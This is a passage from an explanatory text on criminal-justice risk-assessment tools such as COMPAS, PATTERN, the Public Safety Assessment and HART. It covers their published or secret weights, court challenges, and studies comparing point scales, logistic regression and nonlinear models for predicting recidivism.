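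The federal parole board introduced its own scale, the Salient Factor Score, in the early 1970s. Prisoners and judges were pressing the board to give reasons when it refused parole, and in 1976 Congress required it to put specific reasons in writing. The board published the points for each factor and used a chart that combined a prisoner's total with the seriousness of the offence to give the usual range of months in prison.

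The 1981 version of the Salient Factor Score had six items and a maximum of ten points, with more points meaning better prospects. For example, a man might have committed his offence at 24, while not on probation or parole, with two earlier convictions, one earlier prison term that had ended more than three years before, and no history of heroin dependence. He would get one point on each item, and his total of six would put him in the "good" group. With a record of heroin dependence, he would score five and be rated "fair". An examiner could explain that reason to him in one sentence, and he could dispute the entry.

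Later designers often fitted the weights by logistic regression and then rounded them to small whole numbers. Rounding can erase differences between defendants. Suppose the regression gives 0.9 for a pending charge, 0.5 for a past failure to appear in court and 0.3 for being under 23. Dividing by 0.3 and rounding gives 3, 2 and 1 points. Under the original weights, a defendant with only a pending charge scores higher than one with the other two features, 0.9 against 0.8, but on the rounded scale both have 3 points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) explains that good scales like these are hard to derive from data because they need few features and small whole numbers, and their predicted risks must still match observed rates.

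The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool that the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study used, is a scale of this type. The Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 past cases and chose facts that a court can look up without interviewing the defendant. It later published the point values. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the total for new criminal activity, and a total of 1 or 2 becomes a 2 on the six-level scale. This would explain the score of 2 that one of those judges thought was an error.

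### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, described its tool as a weighted sum but did not publish the weights. Its guide for practitioners gives the score for violent recidivism as the sum of five terms, each multiplied by a weight shown only as the letter w. The terms are age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking rules.

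Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that this secrecy prevented him from checking whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The court ruled against him in 2016, reasoning that he could see his scores and check the questionnaire answers and public records behind them. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report that gives a judge the scores must also include a written warning that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had asked whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk. One justice, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

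People who find an error in their risk assessment need the tool's weights to work out how much it changed their score. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down, but he could not show how much it had raised his score. If the tool had used a published point scale, he could have calculated this with one subtraction.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the maker's description is right. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tested it in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), using COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They looked at the lowest score anyone received at each age. People with these scores have little or no criminal history, so their scores should depend almost entirely on age. If age had a single fixed weight, the lowest scores would fall on a straight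 line. Instead, they dropped steeply among young adults and flattened later, so the researchers concluded that COMPAS does not seem to be linear in age. They also found people with serious records and surprisingly low scores, possibly because of data-entry mistakes.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe replied in the same journal that critics were wrong to call COMPAS a black box. Northpointe had already said that its recidivism score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 answers are used to identify what help a person needs. It did not reveal the weights in either statement. Both sides may be partly right about the model's form, because a model that adds a curved function of age to its other terms is still a weighted sum of derived features. But a defendant who took the published formula literally would have expected each year of age to lower the score by the same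 amount.

### The points table that Congress ordered

The First Step Act of 2018 required the attorney general to create a tool that sorts every federal prisoner into one of four levels of recidivism risk. The tool counts as recidivism any new arrest (apart from most traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years of release. The Act also requires the Justice Department to publish the tool on its website, review and validate it every year, and check that it relies on things prisoners can change while in prison.

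A table of points meets these demands easily, though they did not oblige the department to use a linear model. The table fits on two pages, anyone can recompute a score from it, and prisoners can see which lines they could improve. The result was PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Three outside researchers started work in spring 2019, received the data in early May and had a tool ready for release in July. According to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System*, published that month, most risk tools still give every item equal weight, as Burgess did. PATTERN's developers weighted the items because earlier studies had found that weighting improves accuracy.

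They used boosted regression, which fits a long series of models and keeps the features that improve prediction. Unlike the boosted trees in the credit studies, it produced one coefficient per feature, and so a weighted sum. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) shows how a coefficient became points, using age as the example:

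1. The developers sorted age into six categories and numbered them from 0 (over 60) to 5 (under 26).
2. For men and any kind of recidivism, the regression gave the category number a coefficient of 0.07.
3. They turned 0.07 into 7 points per category, so the six age groups get 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 points.

They built four scales this way, one each for general and violent recidivism among men and among women. Because age has a single weight instead of one for each band, moving from any age band to the next changes the score by the same amount. A man's score drops by 7 when he turns 26 and by 7 again when he turns 51, whether or not his risk falls equally at both ages.

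The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, which describes the current version of the table, 1.3, explains another adjustment, in which coefficients between 0.001 and 0.005 became 0.01 so that their features would stay in the tool. On the scale for violent recidivism among men, the number of incident reports (findings that a prisoner broke prison rules) had a coefficient of 0.001, and the number of serious ones had 0.01. Both now add 1 point per step, although the regression coefficient for serious reports was ten times as large.

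Here is the table applied to an invented prisoner who is 28 and has an untreated drug problem, which adds no points.

| | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Age 28 | 28 | 16 |
| 5 criminal history points under the sentencing rules | 16 | 6 |
| One minor act of violence, more than 10 years ago | 1 | 2 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| One incident report, 8 months ago | 2 | 2 |
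| One programme completed | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 42 | 23 |
| Level | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 24) |

His overall level is the higher of the two, so he is medium risk. Risk level affects the time credits that eligible prisoners earn towards early release or home confinement. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days for every 30 instead of 10, and those at medium or high risk have to petition the warden before they can use their credits. The table shows how his level could change. Completing one more programme, finishing residential drug treatment or turning 30 would each bring him to 39 and low risk. Four more months without an incident would lower his score by only 1 point.

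The same arithmetic is discouraging for some prisoners. A 24-year-old with 13 criminal history points and a drug problem starts at 75. If he earns his diploma and completes residential drug treatment, two work programmes and eleven other programmes, he is still at 55, which is high risk. With nothing else on his record, he would not reach low risk until he turned 41. Few prisoners are this young with such a long record, and the Justice Department said of the tool's first version that 99 percent of prisoners could become eligible for early release. But prisoners must first get into the programmes. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that 10 of the 16 prisoners whose files it examined had waited more than two years for at least one programme.

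Publication also changed the tool. The first table took 12 points off a man's score if he had reported to prison voluntarily instead of arriving in custody, the same as for completing more than ten programmes. After public comment and meetings with advocates, the Department of Justice dropped this feature and age at first arrest because people believed that both worsened racial disparities. Dropping them barely changed the tool's accuracy. The department's January 2020 update included worked examples of scoring, and the NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, distributes score sheets for the current version.

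People choose the thresholds separately from the regression. In the reviewers' 2021 draft, the low-risk band for men ended at 32 points on the general scale. The attorney general raised the limit to 39 in April 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact. A man with 39 points is therefore classified as low risk under the adopted rule but would have been medium risk under the draft, with the same facts and weights.

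### What the yearly reviews found

Two criminologists, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, began the first review in August 2020 with the developers' data and code. Some of the mistakes they found were misprints in the official documents, where three rows of points and one set of thresholds differed from the ones the developers had tested. The Bureau of Prisons had put the misprinted values into its own forms and later reassessed 1,745 people because of them.

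Other mistakes were in the features. The developers meant to count completed programmes but counted the ones prisoners had joined. They treated each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme. They measured age at release, but staff score age on the day of the assessment. Someone who completed both kinds of drug treatment got credit only for the less intensive one. The Bureau scored these features as the documents described them, so it applied weights that the developers had estimated for differently defined features.

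The reviewers corrected the features and reran the regression. The weights, which explain each prediction, changed for 37 of the 60 combinations of feature and scale, but as with the Catalan scales, the predictions changed much less. When the reviewers applied both versions to everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020, 10.9 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women moved to a different risk level. Among the men, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium. The old version had rated 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low.

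Publishing the table could expose some mistakes but not others. As printed in July 2019, it subtracted points from the risk scores of prisoners who had completed no vocational courses, but not from those of prisoners who had completed two or more. A careful reader could have spotted that this was backwards, and later versions reverse it. But subtracting 3 points for one programme looks equally sensible whether the developers counted people who finished or people who signed up. Finding that error took access to the code and data, and a law that required someone to check.

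Hand scoring turned out to be a bigger problem than the weights, although adding up fifteen small numbers is easy. When the Bureau compared the levels its staff had worked out on paper with those from a computer program, they differed for more than 20 percent of prisoners. Staff had recorded only the final level, so the Bureau had to collect paper files to find out why. Most of the mistakes involved features that take effort to look up, such as incident reports within the past 120 months, but some involved simple ones, such as a past sex offence.

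Software has calculated every PATTERN score since August 2021. The oldest practical reason for a point scale, that people can calculate scores by hand, therefore no longer applies to PATTERN. Prisoners and their lawyers are now the main people who might add up the points.

PATTERN remains in use. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy dated 7 May 2026, describes it as automated and refers staff and prisoners to public web pages for the scoring rules. GAO confirms that version 1.3 is the latest. The newest revalidation, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and reports AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. The Act still calls for a review every year, but the Bureau's web page listing the reviews,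 *AG Reports on FSA*, shows nothing on PATTERN after August 2024. The separate duty to report to Congress expired in 2025.

The 2024 review also found that Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were less likely to reoffend than white prisoners with the same general score. GAO notes that this over-prediction of risk had worsened for Black people and eased for Hispanic men. Hester and Labrecque also published a revalidation in an academic journal, titled *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). The department hopes that predicting new convictions instead of arrests will narrow the gap, but it does not yet have the data. The public table lets researchers measure the problem, but no one has found a set of points that solves it.

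### Contesting two points

Unlike Loomis, the federal prisoner Fred Cloud could identify the part of his risk score that he disputed. In a petition filed in 2022, he argued that he should have had 0 points for history of violence instead of 2, and that those two points kept him out of the low-risk group. In *Cloud v. Rokosky*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia dismissed the petition in March 2026 because he had left prison the year before. The judge added that the court could not have ordered a new calculation anyway, since the Bureau of Prisons' scoring "is not reviewable", and cited a long line of similar rulings from other districts.

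Another prisoner asked a U.S. District Court to correct his score because the Bureau had counted his conviction for illegally possessing a gun as a violent offence. On the current scales for men, a violent offence adds 5 points to the general recidivism score and 7 to the violent recidivism score. The court denied his petition too. Both men knew which line of the table they disputed, but no court would rule on it. When the Salient Factor Score was in use, Congress required written reasons for each parole refusal. PATTERN's formula is public, but disputes about its entries stay within the Bureau.

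### Random forests in Philadelphia and Durham

Some agencies decided they did not need an additive score. Philadelphia's adult probation department began using random forests around 2009 to decide how closely to supervise people. The statistician Richard Berk and his colleagues built them from the city's records. Each forest sorts people into three groups by whether it predicts they will commit a serious crime, a lesser one or none within two years.

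Berk defended using a random forest by arguing that forecasting and explaining are different jobs. He told *The Atlantic* that he would use shoe size or sunspots if they predicted homicide, even without knowing why. He also stressed that the department could decide in advance how many false alarms it would accept for each dangerous person missed. This is sensible, but it does not require a forest, since moving the threshold of a logistic regression does much the same. The better argument for a forest is accuracy, if it predicts better.

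The setting probably helped as well, because a probation office dividing up its staff's time does not have to defend each score to a defence lawyer in open court.

Durham Constabulary in England used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help officers decide what to do with people they had arrested. It learned from about 104,000 earlier arrests and used 34 features, mostly about past offending but also including age, sex and postcode. People it rated as moderate risk could qualify for Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement. A wrong rating could deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal record.

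Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes, some of whom had worked on HART, defended it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). They pointed out that HART only advised the officer who made the decision, and they proposed that police treat such tools as experiments, with limits and close monitoring. They acknowledged that publishing the whole forest, with its 509 trees and about 4.2 million decision points, would have told an arrested person very little. The list of features was easy to publish, and it drew the most criticism because postcodes can stand in for poverty.

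Durham stopped using HART in 2020, citing the resources needed to update and properly oversee the model. PATTERN needs similar upkeep, as the corrections to its weights showed, but an act of Congress requires the Justice Department to maintain it.

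## How much accuracy linear models give up

A random forest like the ones in Philadelphia and Durham is worth explaining only if it predicts better than a weighted sum. Researchers test this by training both models on the same records and comparing their predictions for people outside those records. On recidivism records, the nonlinear model's AUC is usually about 0.01 higher, and sometimes it is lower. The gap can be larger when the outcome is rare, or when the modeller gives the linear model raw numbers such as age in years.

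### Seven facts about defendants in Florida

In a 2018 paper, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS with a simple linear predictor, using records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County. They counted any new misdemeanour or felony within two years as recidivism. Their logistic regression used seven features: age, sex, the current charge, its severity, and three counts of past offences. It correctly classified 66.6 percent of defendants, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that age and number of prior convictions alone were enough to match COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also trained a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between the two groups, and it did no better than the linear models.

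Only the support vector machine result is direct evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using a linear model. COMPAS may itself be close to a weighted sum, so a linear model that matches its accuracy may only be matching another fairly simple model.

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, trained logistic regression and boosted trees on the same records and the same seven features. He drew 1,000 defendants at random as a test group, trained both models on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95 percent interval for accuracy was 65.0 to 70.3 percent for logistic regression and 65.7 to 71.0 percent for boosted trees.

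He also checked the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a new offence counts as 1 and no new offence as 0. Lower scores are better. Predicting 45 percent for every defendant, roughly the overall rate, would score about 0.25. Logistic regression scored between 0.203 and 0.222, and boosted trees between 0.196 and 0.217.

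Boosted trees probably have a very small lead on these records. They were slightly ahead on accuracy, AUC and Brier score, and their probabilities matched the real rates a little better. The intervals overlap, but an easy test group improves both models' scores at once, so the intervals can overlap even when one model is consistently slightly better.

Accuracy alone can hide bigger differences than this. Dressel and Farid also asked online workers to predict the outcomes, and the majority vote of 20 workers was right 67 percent of the time, about as often as either model. But if the share of workers voting yes is read as a probability, its Brier score is 0.240, barely better than giving everyone the same probability. The workers agreed too often on cases whose outcomes were uncertain.

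### What richer information changed

Seven features give a flexible model little information to use. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and then ran it with more information. They mainly wanted to know whether people could predict as well as statistical models. On the original Florida records, people who learned after each case whether they had been right were 64 percent accurate, COMPAS 65 percent, and a new logistic regression 68 percent.

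They then used records from two other states that had a longer questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory. Some participants saw five facts about each person, and others saw those five plus ten more on matters such as work, education and drug use. The extra facts hardly changed the accuracy of the logistic regression but improved its ranking of people by risk.

Both results can be true because few people in these records had a predicted risk above 50 percent. The most accurate yes/no prediction was "no" for almost everyone, with or without the extra facts. In a Florida dataset where 11 percent of defendants had a new arrest for violence, COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89 percent of the time, and so was a rule that flagged nobody. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how a model ranks people.

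In one of the two states, about 176 of 1,954 people (9 percent) went back to prison. The half of the group that the logistic regression ranked riskiest, using all fifteen facts, contained 80 percent of them. The half that the questionnaire's own score ranked riskiest contained 74 percent. The half that participants without feedback ranked riskiest contained 58 percent, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected from a random half.

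Lin, Jung and colleagues did not report a nonlinear model for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether a random forest would have used the extra information better. It does show that a linear model can benefit from richer records, so an agency that wants better predictions may get more from better data than from a more complicated model.

### How SLIM builds a short scale

The most detailed comparison is by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*. They used records of 33,796 people who left prisons in 15 American states in 1994, with three years of follow-up. From 48 yes/no features, such as "released at 18 to 24" and "five or more prior arrests", they predicted six outcomes separately, ranging from any new arrest (59 percent of people) to an arrest for murder or manslaughter (0.7 percent). They trained models with nine methods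 on two thirds of the people and tested them on the rest.

One of the nine was their own method, SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model. Instead of rounding the weights of a regression, SLIM looks for whole-number weights from the start. It searches for the scale with the lowest value of

(W⁺/N) × missed + (W⁻/N) × false alarms + C₀ × features used + ε × total size of the weights

Here N is the number of people, "missed" counts those who had a new arrest but were not flagged, and "false alarms" counts those who were flagged but had no new arrest. W⁺ and W⁻ set how much each missed person and each false alarm count, and they add up to 2. With 1.5 and 0.5, for example, one missed person counts as much as three false alarms. C₀ is so small that dropping every feature would not make up for one extra error, so it only breaks ties in favour of shorter scales. The even smaller ε makes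 SLIM choose weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2, which classify people identically if the threshold doubles too.

The search also limits each scale to at most eight features with nonzero weights, and each weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10. That still leaves about ten billion billion possible scales, not counting the choice of threshold. The search is an integer program, like the one that finds recourse, and the software can discard large families of scales at once by proving that none of them beats the best one found so far. Zeng and colleagues stopped it after four hours, kept 500 candidate scales, and then found the best weights for each candidate's features. This last step takes seconds because five yes/no features, for instance, allow only 32 different records.

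For any new arrest, SLIM produced this scale, which predicts an arrest when the total is above 1:

- released at 18 to 24: 2 points
- five or more prior arrests: 2 points
- a prior arrest for a misdemeanour: 1 point
- no prior arrests: −1 point
- released at 40 or older: −1 point

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, so the scale does not flag him. One prior arrest of any kind would raise his score to at least 2, and the scale would flag him. A 45-year-old with six prior arrests, none for a misdemeanour, also scores 1, so it does not flag him either.

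In the test group, this scale flagged 76.6 percent of the people who had a new arrest and 44.5 percent of those who did not. Among 1,000 released prisoners, it would correctly flag about 452 of the 590 with a new arrest and wrongly flag about 182 of the other 410. A nonlinear model, a decision tree with at most eight end points, would correctly flag 467 and wrongly flag 196. Each classifies about 680 people correctly. A logistic regression shortened to the same length by the usual penalty method classifies only 649 correctly, so the careful search did improve on ordinary short linear models.

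### Six outcomes and their scores

The table gives AUCs for the main methods. The Florida row shows the intervals that Bansak calculated. The other rows come from Zeng and colleagues, whose logistic regression penalizes the squares of the weights.

| Outcome | Share with the outcome | Logistic regression | Point scale (SLIM) | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New offence in 2 years, Florida, 7 features | 45% | 0.69 to 0.75 | not tested | 0.71 to 0.76 | not tested |
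| Any arrest in 3 years, 15 states, 48 features | 59% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence, same data | 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence, same data | 19% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Domestic violence, same data | 3.5% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sexual violence, same data | 3.0% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Fatal violence, same data | 0.7% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

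Logistic regression is never more than 0.02 behind boosted trees, and it is ahead of them for sexual violence. The point scale uses at most a sixth of the features and is no more than 0.01 behind on the common outcomes. For fatal violence, the scale is 0.06 behind logistic regression, which is also linear, so most of the loss there comes from keeping the scale short.

The table probably understates how well random forests can predict rare outcomes. Zeng and colleagues calculated each AUC from 19 yes/no models trained with different values of W⁺. A method that flags nobody at any setting gets 0.50, even if its graded scores (for a forest, the share of trees that vote yes) would have ranked people fairly well. SLIM's AUC also comes from 19 different scales, so a court that wanted one scale with several risk levels might get somewhat worse results.

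Yes/no features also favour linear models, because splitting a number into bands lets a weighted sum follow a curve. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the original numbers, such as age in years, and again with the numbers and the yes/no features together. These repeats did not include SLIM. Across all three versions, the best nonlinear score is 0.01 higher than the best linear score for any arrest, drug offences, general violence and domestic violence, and 0.01 lower for sexual violence. Choosing the best scores after seeing the test results slightly favours the nonlinear methods, because more of them were tested.

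Fatal violence was the exception. A support vector machine reached 0.74 with the original numbers, compared with 0.69 for the best logistic regression. This was the study's largest lead for a nonlinear method when each method could use the features that suited it best.

That lead may be partly luck. Only about 240 of the 33,796 people had an arrest for murder or manslaughter, which leaves about 80 in the test group. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.7 measured on so few cases has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But when the researchers added the yes/no features back, the support vector machine fell to 0.70, and a method that had found a real pattern should not lose most of its advantage because of redundant columns.

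### The dispute over hand-built features

Criminologists were already arguing in 2013 about how much accuracy linear models give up. According to Zeng and colleagues, Richard Berk, who built Philadelphia's random forests, and his co-author Justin Bleich held that machine learning is substantially more accurate, while the Dutch researchers Tollenaar and van der Heijden found "no real advantage" over logistic regression, provided people had prepared the features properly.

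This condition explains much of the disagreement. With yes/no features, boosted trees scored 0.78 for domestic violence and logistic regression scored 0.77. With the original numbers, boosted trees scored 0.77, but the same form of logistic regression fell to 0.70. Someone who compared the methods on the original numbers would report a gap of 0.07 and recommend machine learning, while someone who first banded the numbers into yes/no features would report a gap of 0.01 and see no reason to use it. Boosted trees find the bands themselves, but a linear model needs an expert to choose them, and accuracy tables don't show that work.

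Zeng and colleagues argue that the better method depends on the decision. Sentencing calls for few false alarms, while screening people for help calls for few misses, so they compare methods across the whole range of thresholds. On their data, the good methods performed similarly across the range, but two models with the same AUC can in principle be good at opposite ends of it.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) later found similar results for common outcomes. It used pretrial records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six kinds of crime over six months and over two years, counting only new charges that led to a conviction. Nonlinear models that people could not read did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the twelve problems. The best interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety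 Assessment. But some of those interpretable models give each feature its own curve, so the result supports readable models in general more than plain weighted sums.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one state tended to predict less well in the other. An agency that buys a tool built elsewhere may therefore lose accuracy, whether or not the tool is linear.

Linear models also differ in accuracy. When Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim compared ways of scoring prisoners, the simplest scale, which weighted every item equally as Burgess had done, did worse than the rest. Boosted trees won the National Institute of Justice's public forecasting contest, which used records of people on parole in Georgia, but in January 2025 the institute described the winning margins as practically meaningless.

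### Why the scores come out so close

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 60 of them will be arrested again. A model has to give identical records the same answer, so the best it can do is predict a new arrest for all 100 and be correct for 60 of them. This limit, caused by class overlap, applies to neural networks as well as point scales. Before searching for a scale, SLIM's software finds people with the same features and opposite outcomes and calculates the minimum number of errors any scale must make.

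Better data could lower that floor, but the 1994 records left out much of what might help. They had little on education, nothing on employment or family history, and a valid entry on drug treatment for fewer than 14 percent of prisoners.

Risk also moves in only one direction as each of the strongest features increases. In the 15-state records, 71 percent of people released at ages 18 to 24 had a new arrest, and the share fell steadily with age to 41 percent among those 40 or older. The share was 32 percent for people with no prior arrests and 70 percent for people with five or more. If risk always falls with age and rises with prior arrests, a weighted sum will rank people in nearly the same order as a model that can fit curves.

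The two features don't interact much either. Overall, 59 percent of people had a new arrest, or odds of 1.44 to 1. Being released at 18 to 24 multiplies those odds by about 1.7, and having five or more prior arrests multiplies them by about 1.6. If the two effects multiply, as logistic regression assumes, people with both should have odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of a new arrest. The actual figure was 83 percent. This is a rough check, since young people have had less time to collect arrests, but it suggests that the interaction adds only a few points of risk for a nonlinear model to capture.

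Most of the other features repeat what age and criminal record already show. Adding race to the 48 features changed the AUC of almost every method by 0.01 or less.

The Rashomon effect is another reason to look for a simple model that predicts well, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. In predicting any new arrest, eight of the nine methods had an AUC of 0.72 or 0.73, although they built their predictions in very different ways. With so many good models, some may be short and linear. SLIM found one for most of the six outcomes, but for fatal violence its best scales were clearly worse than a longer linear model.

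### Where a flexible model gains

When features interact, a weighted sum of them can make errors that no choice of weights will fix. In an invented example, a prison course lowers the rearrest rate of young people from 60 to 40 percent but raises that of older people from 40 to 60 percent, perhaps because it puts them among younger people. The example has 100 young people and 100 older people, and half of each group takes the course.

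A nonlinear model flags young people who did not take the course and older people who did, and it is correct for 120 of the 200 people. A weighted sum of age group and course can't flag exactly those two groups. The best one gives one of the four groups the opposite prediction from the nonlinear model and is correct for 110 people. Adding the feature "older and took the course" closes the gap, but someone has to think of it, and 48 yes/no features form 1,128 possible pairs.

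Flexible models search those pairs automatically, but they need data on many people to do it reliably. If only 30 people share a combination, a high arrest rate among them may be chance, and a model that treats chance as a pattern will predict badly for the next 30. With millions of records, the same combination might cover thousands of people. A linear model's small loss of accuracy on a few thousand defendants therefore doesn't show that a national lender would lose as little, because the lender may have enough records to find patterns that a county can't.

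Rare outcomes are more likely to depend on unusual combinations of facts, which favours flexible models, but they also provide few examples to learn from, which favours linear ones. That may be why scores for fatal violence varied so much, from 0.50 to 0.74, depending on the method and the features.

None of these comparisons includes tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one right away. These models might find patterns in samples too small for boosted trees, but they would still have to give two people with identical records the same prediction.

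### What a small gap means in people

An AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.72 means that, out of 100 random pairs of one person who had a new arrest and one who did not, the model puts one more pair in the right order. To turn scores into decisions, an agency has to set a threshold. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the agency accepts wrongly flagging 20 percent of the people who will have no new arrest, the better model flags 51 percent of those who will have one, and the other flags about 49 percent. Among 1,000 people released in the 15 states, the better model would correctly flag about ten more, with the same number of false alarms.

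The Florida results show that two models can have similar error totals but differ in whom they misclassify. At the midpoints of the intervals Bansak reports, logistic regression makes about 323 mistakes per 1,000 defendants and boosted trees about 316. But boosted trees miss 23 fewer people who reoffend and wrongly flag 16 more who do not. An agency could probably get much of the same shift by lowering the threshold of the logistic regression, which would not be considered a gain in accuracy.

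A small difference in accuracy still matters to the people whose predictions it changes. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues made this point in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* about the slight edge that COMPAS had over individual online workers, writing that how much it matters depends on "which side of the 'correctional desk' you sit on". The same argument applies to a slight edge for boosted trees over linear models. A defendant whom the linear model wrongly flags is worse off, even if few others are in the same position.

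However, the same defendant might be one of the 16 whom the boosted trees wrongly flag, and he would then find it harder to show why. An agency might also give up on the complicated model, as Durham did. Zeng and colleagues cite the criminologist Greg Ridgeway's argument that a decent transparent model in use does more good than a better one that goes unused.

When an outcome is rare, even a large gap in AUC may not justify acting on a score. Of the 33,796 people, about 240 were arrested for fatal violence. If the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.74 for that outcome are taken at face value, with the same bell curves and the same 20 percent false alarm rate, the linear model would catch about 105 of them and the support vector machine about 125. With either model, the agency would wrongly flag about 6,700 people, and more than 98 percent of those it flagged would have no arrest for killing anyone.

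## Whether high-dimensional data are nearly linearly separable

The claim that data with many features are nearly linearly separable can mean that a flat boundary divides the people who had the outcome from those who did not with hardly any errors, or that the best possible boundary is nearly flat, however many errors it makes. When linear and nonlinear models predict recidivism about equally well, that supports at most the second claim. Both kinds of model are right about two thirds of the time on the Florida records, so about one person in three is on the wrong side of the boundary.

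Similar accuracy from a flat and a curved boundary is weak evidence that the best boundary is nearly flat. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 prisoners each have a 52 percent risk of a new arrest. A curved boundary that flags all 1,000 makes about 480 errors among them, and a flat boundary that flags none makes about 520. If the boundaries agree on the other 9,000 prisoners, their accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points, but they classify one prisoner in ten differently.

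### What real datasets look like

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who wrote that real datasets are close to linearly separable, tested this on 13 datasets. For each one, they looked for the flat boundary with the fewest errors. They also calculated the most records any rule could get right, given that some nearly identical records have opposite outcomes. The table shows six of the datasets, along with the share of records one would get right by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

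| What the rule predicts | Same answer for everyone | Best flat boundary found | Any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether a breast tumour is benign | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| Whether a bank's client opens an account | 89% | 90% | 97% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Credit risk | 52% | 70% | 79% |
| Recidivism in Broward County | 54% | 65% | 68% |

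A flat boundary separates the mushrooms and nearly separates the tumours. *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025) found that logistic regression was about 97 percent accurate on breast cancer data, and that combining many decision trees added less than one percentage point. A mushroom is already edible or poisonous, and a tumour already benign or malignant, when someone records its features. Recidivism and default happen later and depend partly on events that no record contains, which is probably why a flat boundary does much worse at predicting them.

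Moshkovitz and colleagues count ten of the 13 datasets as close to linearly separable, including the one on the bank's clients. But only 11 percent of those clients opened an account, so the linear classifier's 90 percent accuracy is barely better than the 89 percent from predicting "no" for everyone.

They also report that, on average, the flat boundary classifies 6.77 percentage points fewer records correctly than the best possible rule. This probably overstates how much a curved boundary would help, because the best possible rule can get any unique record right by memorising it. The credit data have 17 yes/no features, which allow 131,072 different records, and only 10,459 people, so many people may have a record that nobody else shares. On people outside the training data, decision trees were right 71 percent of the time and point scales 71 or 72 percent, so the nine-point gap in the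 table disappeared.

Other comparisons on new cases are mixed. *A JEPA Recipe for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares logistic regression with two versions of a tabular foundation model. On credit applications, logistic regression was right 86.7 percent of the time and the foundation models 87.3 and 88.3 percent, but on income the foundation models led by about three and four points. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' tests, the largest gap was on a dataset of car ratings, where trees were right 97 percent of the time and the better point scale 91 percent. The best boundary often seems to be nearly flat, but having many features doesn't guarantee it.

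### People with the same record and opposite outcomes

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe each of 6,907 people in Broward County with twelve yes/no features. Of these people, 852 have the same value for every feature. They are men aged 26 to 45 with more than three prior convictions and no juvenile offences. Within two years, 542 of them reoffended and 310 did not.

Because of this overlap, no model, linear or not, can do better than flagging all 852 men and being wrong about 310 of them.

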